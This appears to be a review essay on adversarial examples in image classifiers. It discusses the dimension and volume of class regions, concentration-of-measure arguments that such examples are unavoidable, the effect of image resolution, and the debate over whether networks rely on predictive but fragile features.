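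Other measurements in the paper are consistent with this. The variances of the ordinary network's samples cluster tightly around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform static (1/12), and the samples contain equal amounts of fine and coarse detail, as white noise does. Static would also explain the result for the gibberish prompt, because a measurement dominated by it would come out the same for any prompt. If the climbs had started from single-colour images, which differ from one another in only three numbers, equally small moves would have left the participation ratio near 3.

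The sampling shows that nearly every random image has a confident example of each class close by. This is surprising, since it holds far from any photograph, but it tells us little about how much volume each class region fills. The slices that Fort and colleagues search have a similar limit, because a search within a slice can find a region that takes up very little space. They recommend their method partly because it finds points that random sampling would probably miss.

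### Counting labels on random images

A more direct way to estimate volume is to feed a network random images and count the labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on a small scale and found many "frogs" and no "airplanes" in random noise. Later experiments gave even more lopsided results. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all random noise "bird". The same thing happened after retraining from new starting weights and with other network designs. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to networks trained on handwritten digits. One network labelled most of them "8", and two networks of other designs labelled none of them "1". With patterned noise, one ImageNet network used only two of the 1,000 classes.

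The region where a network confidently assigns a label is part of the whole region where it assigns that label, so the confident regions can be no larger than these counts suggest. Class regions therefore seem to have very unequal volumes, with one or two filling nearly all of input space and others too small to show up in a million draws. Yet Salvatore and colleagues found nearly the same participation ratio for all ten classes of their ordinary network. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and not all of the noise was uniform, but it suggests that a region can come close to every image even if it fills almost none of the volume of input space.

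Random draws also miss rare outputs. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from physics to find them. Its sampler keeps a running estimate of how many images produce each output score, and uses gradients to steer towards scores with low counts. On a toy problem small enough to enumerate, the estimate matched the true distribution. When the method was applied to networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, the great majority of all possible images received strongly negative scores, meaning the networks confidently classified them as one of the two digits. Even among images with the same scores as real digits, unrecognisable images vastly outnumbered recognisable ones.

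That last result supports the part of Salvatore and colleagues' argument that they call "exponential misalignment", the claim that networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people do. The claim can hold even if the regions don't fill the cube. There are about 10^7398 different 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size, so a class region that contained one in every 10^1000 of them would still have about 10^6398 images, nearly all of which would look like static to a person.

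The estimate for humans is less certain. The figure of 10 or 20 dimensions describes collections of photographs, but people also recognise cats in many images that no camera would produce. They still see a cat when faint static is added to a photograph, and if such images count, the human set is also full-dimensional in the strict sense. Faint static barely changes the participation ratio, but heavy static around a picture changes it a great deal.

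If photographs of cats with a participation ratio of 20 are shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and each is placed in a 224-by-224 frame of static, the participation ratio of the whole set is about 320, assuming the photographs vary as much per pixel value as the static does. With photographs of 56 by 56 pixels it is about 5,000, and a person would still see the cat. People and networks surely differ in what they accept, but the participation ratio depends heavily on which images are included, and Salvatore and colleagues included noise images on one side of the comparison and only natural images on the other.

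### What the trend across networks says about cause

The comparison of 18 networks is the best evidence that dimension is related to robustness, because in the robust networks the participation ratio is far below that of static. Salvatore and colleagues treat the comparison as confirming two predictions, that robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions and that images lie farther from those regions, but the sampling method links dimension to distance.

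Uniform static has a total variance of 3,072/12, or 256. If the climb to high confidence adds a random shift with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions shared by all the samples, the participation ratio of the finished samples is about 3,071, ignoring the walls of the cube. If the average squared length is 300 over the same directions, the ratio is about 318, which is about the level that Salvatore and colleagues report for their most robust networks. A long climb therefore produces a low participation ratio by itself, so the low dimension may be a result of the distance instead of its cause.

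The distance to a class region is nearly the same thing as robustness. For example, the distance from a photograph of a dog to the confident cat region is the length of the shortest attack that makes the network confidently classify the photograph as a cat. Adversarial training is meant to make such attacks harder, so we would expect it to increase this distance.

The fixed threshold may exaggerate the growth. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more on test photographs, while robust ones give about 60% to 70%. A threshold of 90% is therefore extreme for robust networks, and gradient ascent has to push further to reach it. Sampling each network at its own typical confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

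Distance to a confident region is also only a loose guide to how often attacks succeed. In the most robust networks, the average squared distances reach several hundred. One of these networks has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, so attackers still fool it on 29% of test images, using perturbations with a squared length of at most 3. An attack only has to reach the nearest point where any wrong class scores highest, even if the network's confidence there is low. The average distance to a high-confidence region of a particular class is a poor measure of how close that point is.

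Dimension is also a loose guide to robustness. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% has class regions with participation ratios from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". Its frog region spreads over nearly as many directions as the frog region of a network with no robustness.

Earlier results point the other way. Using their slices, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to a standard set of 15 image corruptions. Dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network. It fell when they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing useful about new images. The two sets of results, from papers that Fort and Ganguli both worked on, can both be true because they concern different kinds of robustness and because the slices measure dimension differently, with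 a lower confidence threshold. The 2022 paper also did not compare networks with different amounts of adversarial training. But high dimension can't be harmful in general if it accompanies better accuracy and resistance to noise.

A correlation across trained networks cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because adversarial training changes dimension, distance, confidence and much else at once. An experiment would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and test whether robustness increases.

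Fort and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowers the dimension of the class regions. For small groups, the number of dimensions lost is roughly the sum of the numbers missing from each network's regions. In the ellipsoid formula, going from 3,060 dimensions to 2,960 would add about 14 to the squared distance, which is more than four times the squared distance the usual budget allows. If low dimension is enough to protect a network, an average of enough ordinary networks should be hard to attack. Transfer is a reason to doubt this, since an adversarial example that pushes most of the networks towards the same wrong class will usually fool their average too.

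## The view that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Some theorists argue that no design or training method could remove adversarial examples. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. If a classifier's errors form such a set, almost every input is close to an error. The proofs concern only how close inputs are to errors, so the error region can have any shape and fill very little volume.

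### How rare errors end up near everything

On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, about 99.7% of points are in a given hemisphere or within a twentieth of the radius of it. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest share of the sphere within that distance. Any set that covers half the sphere, even one made of scattered specks or thin bands, is therefore within a twentieth of the radius of at least 99.7% of points.

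An accurate classifier errs on far less than half of its inputs, so Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, widen the error set twice. Suppose that the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and that widening any half of the space by a distance b covers more than 99% of it. If widening the error set by b covered half the space or less, the remaining points would make up at least half. Widening those points by b would then cover more than 99% of the space, including at least one error. This is impossible because every remaining point is further than b from every error. The first widening therefore covers more than half the space, and the second covers more than 99%.

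For inputs made of n independent values, their bound can be stated as the number of values an attacker has to change. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with 3,072 values, changing about 170 values is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. With 150,528 values, the number is about 1,180, which is less than 1% of the input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a similar result for strings of random bits, where changing on the order of √n bits raises the error rate from 1% to one half. A proof that errors are nearby doesn't provide a way to find them, and *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats the existence of nearby errors and the means of finding them as separate questions. But for independent values, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides a polynomial-time attack.

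Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on trained networks. One class was points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other was points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A gradient attack that could only move along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

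They also proved a limit for any model that classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly:

average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution's values fall. For an error rate of 1%, this number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. For one error in ten million, the limit is about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit.

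The limit doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and such a model exists for the spheres. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million points, it met this condition. When they trained it on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, because these errors mostly cancel out on a typical point. They also started training from a perfect solution, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which can fall while the worst-case loss rises.

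### Images that spread evenly over the cube

Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that covers even perfect classifiers. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest density of that class anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

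1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The proof starts with the region covered by all the other labels, which is at least half the cube. Expanding this region by ε leaves at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's volume uncovered, and only images in the uncovered part are safe. Since the density of the class is at most U, the uncovered part contains at most a fraction U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class's images.

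If a class spreads evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the bound for a perturbation of length 1 is 1 − 0.0069, or about 99.3%. But the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the cube, so at least half of these images are misclassified without any perturbation. A fairer example has ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, and a classifier that makes no errors. By a sharper version of the bound, also in the paper, at least 94% of images are then within 0.5 of a point with another label, and at least 99.9% are within 1.

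The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions. Higher dimension matters because it makes a perturbation of a given length harder to see. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps. Over 150,528 values, it changes each by about two thirds of a step. The guarantee is much weaker in the maximum norm. For the same ten classes and a budget of 8/255, it covers only about 13% of images, and Shafahi and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be improved much in general.

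Television static spreads evenly over the cube, so the theory does describe it. The same inequality implies that 99% of random images are within 2.8 of any region that fills a millionth of the cube, and within 4.6 of any region that fills 10⁻²⁰ of it. Two random images are typically 22.6 apart. These short distances to even tiny regions may explain why Salvatore and colleagues could move static into any class with a small change, whatever the dimension of the class regions.

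For photographs, by contrast, the guarantee for a perturbation of length 1 disappears once U exceeds about 145. To reach that density, a class only has to spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.998 instead of 1. For a perturbation of length 10, nearly half the distance between two random images, sides of 0.90 are enough to remove the guarantee.

### Classes that fill almost no volume

If cats and trucks each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, then a change too small to see would turn most real cats into something else. People can tell cats from trucks, and faint changes don't confuse them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this observation into a theorem about the data. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier resists perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ of inputs, then at least one class has all but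 a share δ of its images in a set with a volume of at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume to which the classifier gives that label. The reason is that a safe image must lie at least ε inside its label's region, and in high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer removes nearly all of the volume. In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.01, less than one part in 20 trillion remains.

Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is strongest for evenly spread data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localised" instead.

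Localisation isn't enough for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Suppose all but a share δ of each class's images lie in that class's own set, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of length ε. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except where these enlarged sets overlap.

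One example from Pal and colleagues shows how this avoids the impossibility proofs. On a sphere in n dimensions, the first class lies within 0.1 of a point P, and the second is spread evenly over the rest. They concentrate the first class near P so that its points' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, whereas in an evenly filled cap nearly all the points would be at the edge. A perturbation of length 0.01 can therefore push only a tenth of the first class over the edge. Most of the second class is also safe, because it lies about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P. The density at P is infinite, so the formula of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness here.

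Robust classifiers may also be possible for digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the MNIST digits and whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. A network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than its error rate required.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi found a way to apply concentration of measure even when images fill almost none of the cube. As Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it, the argument assumes that a smooth generator turns normally distributed random numbers into images. Those random numbers fill their own space, so a short step there is enough to change the label, and a smooth generator turns that step into a limited change in the image. The size of that change depends on the generator, and a change that is small compared with the differences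 between images could still be easy to see.

Adding normally distributed noise to a photograph also meets the conditions of the theorems, because the noisy copies follow a known distribution however localised the photographs are. Ford and colleagues use this to go beyond their comparison with linear models and bound the distance to an error for any model. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ in each value and a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is less than one half. Then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A linear model with the same error rate would have its boundary at that distance from the original photograph.

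In the five networks Ford and colleagues tested, the distances were already close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing the errors on noisy images. But the theorem covers only the noisy copies, which look grainy, so the original photograph could still be far from any error.

An adversarially trained MNIST network shows that gap, since it resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate on noisy digits. The link to noise also doesn't extend to every kind of corruption. Under the most severe contrast change, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

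### What happens as resolution rises

Shafahi and colleagues prove that higher dimension by itself need not make pictures easier to attack. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at a distance ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε, and the reverse also holds. The Euclidean length of each picture also grows by a factor of b, so the distance stays the same relative to that length.

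In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary networks became easier to fool on enlarged digits. After adversarial training, though, the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the width of the picture doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. The researchers therefore attribute the ordinary networks' weakness to the training process. They also found that CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 values each, were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136 values. They think this is mainly because photographs are more varied, so their classes are less dense.

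High-resolution photographs contain details that enlarged digits lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to name the generator. They trained 192 networks, combining four designs with four training or defence methods.

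To check whether the classes are localised, they first fitted a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. For the seed pictures, the typical side fell from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96 by 96. Neighbouring pixels in a detailed photograph are often nearly equal, so extra pixels add little variation.

Part of the fall comes from the small number of samples. At the largest size, about 30,000 altered copies of 300 seed pictures per class had to fill a box with 27,648 dimensions, and too few samples make a box look thinner than it is. If the samples were independent and normally distributed, I would expect this to shrink the typical side by about 30%, far less than the measured eightfold fall. But copies of the same pictures aren't independent.

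With classes this localised, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues could guarantee adversarial examples only for perturbations larger than the typical difference between two random images. Attacks still became easier as image size increased. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared error per value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from the smallest to the largest images by about sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB.

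Mean squared error is an average over all the values, and the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root gives the Euclidean length, which often moved the other way:

| Network | Error per value, 64 px (millionths) | Error per value, 400 px (millionths) | Length, 64 px | Length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
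| Food-30, ordinary ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary EfficientNet | 6.36 | 0.758 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

In the first three rows, the nearest errors that the attack found moved to more than twice the Euclidean distance. They came closer only in the last row. Error per value is probably the better guide to what a person would notice, and by that measure the attacks became harder to see. But these results don't show that adversarial regions generally move closer in Euclidean distance as dimension rises.

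Geometry doesn't force the fall in error per value either. A classifier for 256-pixel pictures could average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to the robust 64-pixel network. Averaging shortens any perturbation at least fourfold, so on Food-30 an attacker would need a length of about 7.9 to fool this combined classifier. A length of only 4.1 was enough to fool the robust network trained directly on 256-pixel pictures. Shrinking the picture might reduce accuracy on clean images, but the comparison shows that a more robust classifier was available in the larger space and that training didn't produce it.

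Perturbations had to be moderately longer to produce a wrong label chosen in advance than to produce any wrong label. On Food-30, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that they were about 1.9 times as long at the smallest size and 1.6 times as long at the largest. For evenly spread data, they prove that the extra length is at most about 1.5 if the chosen label covers a thousandth of the cube.

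They leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, and they suggest that vulnerability grows faster where a network has to rely on weak cues. The traces that an image generator leaves in a picture may be enough to identify it but faint enough for a tiny perturbation to erase.

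## The view that networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain many patterns as faint and as predictive as the traces of an image generator. People can't see these patterns, but networks learn them because they predict the labels of new images. An attacker fools a network by changing the patterns so that they indicate a different label. If this is right, a network may be vulnerable even though nothing went wrong in its training.

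### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal in it looks. They scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

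average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this stays true after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way the budget allows:

average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but the attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

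Two hypothetical measurements of a picture illustrate the difference. The broad one averages 5 in one class and −5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class. The faint one averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the broad measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the faint one has a usefulness of 0.89. An attacker who can move the picture by a Euclidean distance of 0.2 can lower the broad measurement's usefulness only to 0.68, but can lower the faint one's to −0.89.

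In the simplest kind of training that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the classifier takes a weighted sum of its features, and the loss is minus the average of y times that sum. Each feature lowers the loss in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness. Suppose both measurements are normally distributed and vary independently within each class. A classifier that uses only the broad one is then right 84.1% of the time, and the best combination of the two is right 98.7%, so training for accuracy favours the combination. An attack of length 0.2 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 83.1% and the combination's to 9.0%.

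### Two ways of measuring distance

Those numbers are a small case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically. Each class is a normally distributed cloud of points. One cloud has its centre at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier predicts the label

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ).

When the measurements vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each one by its variance. In effect, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's step is limited in ordinary Euclidean length. A step of 0.2 is 4 standard deviations along the faint measurement but only 0.04 along the broad one.

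Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to this mismatch. They consider an attacker who pays a penalty C for longer perturbations, and show that the attack raises the loss by the sum, over all directions, of

(1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1,

where σ² is the variance in that direction. The term grows quickly as the variance shrinks towards 1/C, so directions in which the data hardly vary do most of the damage. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

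Adversarial training in this model leaves the centres alone and inflates the variances. A direction with true variance s gets the value

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance of the broad measurement barely changes, from 25 to 25.2, but that of the faint one rises from 0.0025 to about 0.117. The classifier now treats the faint measurement as noisy and gives it about a fiftieth of its former weight. It is right 86.1% of the time without an attack and 81.8% of the time under one.

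Robustness reduces accuracy here because the faint measurement carries information. But the account doesn't depend on this trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces one that is accurate but fragile.

### A training set without the fragile patterns

Nobody can list the features in a collection of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter, treating the values in its last layer before the output as the robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its last-layer values were close to those of the training image. They gave the resulting image the training image's label. The starting image is unrelated to that label,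 so patterns that the filter network does not respond to should no longer predict it.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they built another training set with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | No attack | Euclidean budget 0.25 | Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
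| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed images therefore produced some robustness, though far less than the filter network had. Starting from noise instead of other photographs raised the last figure for the robust filter to 29.40%.

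Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, they measured 18.9% accuracy under attack, close to the original result. At 4/255 in the maximum norm, half the usual budget, a network trained on the filtered images scored 12.4%. They also trained networks on the filtered images using methods that need no labels, and one of these methods scored 0.23%. They conclude that changing the data isn't enough to make a network robust.

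### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from the fragile patterns alone. They perturbed each training image, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. Then they stored the perturbed image with that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of birds labelled "cat" and pictures of deer labelled "dog".

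When they chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, the figure was 87.9%.

If the attack had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the new network should have failed on real photographs. For example, the first network might give a large weight to some pattern that has no connection with cats in real photographs. An attacker could add the pattern to make the network answer "cat", and a second network could learn from the perturbed images that the pattern goes with "cat". But learning this would not help the second network recognize cats in real photographs.

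A harder version always uses the next class in the list as the wrong label, so every bird becomes a "cat". A network could then fit the training set perfectly from the visible content alone, by learning to call birds cats. The trained network gave 43.7% of the test photographs their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted one. On Restricted ImageNet, 64.4% were correct. As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, and the result reversed, with 5.8% of labels correct and 65.5% shifted.

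### Leakage from visible features

The online journal *Distill* published several commentaries on these experiments together. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed that the perturbations might slightly strengthen robust features as well as flip fragile ones. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. If the attack then nudges the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned class in each image, a weak correlation appears, which a network could learn from.

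Goh measured the leak with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. When trained on the random-label set using only those features, a linear model classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly. When trained on the shifted-label set, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is below chance.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would give from both CIFAR-10 figures, leakage explains at least a quarter of the random-label result. It could explain more, since Goh used only linear features. The result with shifted labels still holds, because the robust features in that set point to the wrong answer. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that worry about leakage was one of the main reasons they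 had built the shifted-label set.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Standard attacks follow the gradient towards the target class, so they may pick up predictive patterns even where the network has other weaknesses. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to avoid those patterns. He trained ten further networks on the same task and searched for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

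loss of the attacked network on x′ with the target label + average loss of the other ten on x′ with the true label.

The perturbation has to fool one network while leaving the others correct. It fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time, but freshly trained networks gave the target label in less than 2% of cases. With standard attacks, freshly trained networks gave the target label in 52% of cases for the maximum norm and 82% for the Euclidean norm.

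Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels:

| Perturbations used for training | Budget | Test photographs given the correct label | Given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard attack | Euclidean, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack | Euclidean, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, new attack | Euclidean, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
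| Nakkiran, new attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the new perturbations learned to call birds cats, as one would expect from a training set that is simply wrong.

Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile pattern. Every image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had learned 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

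Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing a network's bugs will therefore not remove the vulnerability. They add that in their own set with shifted labels, networks relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible content. The table shows that this depends on the attack. When Nakkiran used the standard attack in the maximum norm, networks relied more on the visible content. Even so, the score of 23.7% for that attack is far above the 2.5% for his own, so the networks did learn something about real photographs from the standard perturbations.

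Nakkiran also calls the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Changing any robust feature's values only on perturbed images, which never occur in the data, leaves the feature exactly as useful but lets an attacker flip it, so every data set has non-robust features by this definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) describes another loophole in the definition, which is to add a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. The sum is useful, but an attacker can flip it by changing the useless part.

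Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such combinations, but they point out that these can't explain the experiment's results. An attack on Goh's combined feature would leave its useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on real photographs. The training results are therefore better evidence than the definition, which is too loose to identify the patterns that matter.

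### Copying the first network

In his commentary, Eric Wallace raised another possibility, that the second network distils the first. Networks can learn from mislabelled images even when nobody has perturbed them. A mediocre network might call a horse on a green background a "frog", because frogs often appear against green. A network trained on such errors learns to connect green with frogs, and so recognises some real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because the second network copies the features of the first and does well on new photographs only if those features are predictive.

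Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how the copying happens in a simple case. They consider two classes, a network with one hidden layer, and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network has a flat decision boundary, and the best perturbation of length ε is

δ = ε · (target label) · (Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ) / (length of that sum),

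where xₖ are the training images, yₖ their labels and λₖ positive weights. A perturbation towards "cat" is thus a faint blend of all the cats minus a blend of all the dogs. It looks like noise when the blend contains enough unrelated images, but it holds information about every one of them.

Multiplying this perturbation by its target label gives the same result for every image, so the perturbations add up over a training set. The visible contents mostly cancel if the labels are random. Suppose each CIFAR-10 photograph is a distance of about 14 from the average photograph, and a simple learner multiplies each of 50,000 photographs by its random label and averages the results. The visible contents leave a remainder of length about 14/√50,000, or 0.06. Perturbations of length 0.5 still have length 0.5 after averaging, about eight times as much.

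Kumano and colleagues prove that with enough images and dimensions, the second network gives the same answers as the first, except on inputs that closely resemble a few of the training images. The proof requires very small perturbations. The largest size it allows shrinks by the square root of the number of training images, which is a factor of 224 for 50,000 images, while the perturbation sizes used in practice don't shrink as images are added. A follow-up paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the requirement that the images be perpendicular and covers any distribution of data, provided the network is wide enough.

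In their experiments, networks trained on perturbed images with random wrong labels reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST and 77.1% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 54.9% when the perturbations changed only a few pixels per image. They also added perturbations to pure noise, so the second network's training data contained no photographs or digits. That network classified 27.9% of MNIST digits correctly but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

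In one test, they trained a network on random noise images with random labels, so it could only memorise the labels. A second network, trained only on perturbed noise, then reproduced up to 99% of those labels. Perturbations can therefore transmit labels that a network has memorised. Ilyas and colleagues scored their second network on test photographs that the first had never seen, so their result is evidence that perturbations can also carry patterns that predict the labels of new images.

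*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric reading of the same experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary runs just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. An attack moves the cats slightly below the boundary and the guacamole slightly above it. A second network has to separate these displaced images, so it learns nearly the same boundary, and real cats end up on its "cat" side again. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because the side of the boundary on which a new photograph lies is a function that predicts its label, and so is a feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

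### Patterns that other training methods ignore

A pattern that helps predict labels might be useless for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with three kinds of training that need no labels. A network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling) or to remove noise (diffusion models). After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with original images.

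Images filtered by a robust network kept most of their usefulness under every training method, with worst ratios of 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and 0.672 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For images filtered by an ordinary network, the worst ratios were 0.307 and 0.134, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for these images was 0.645 when the networks trained with labels, but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

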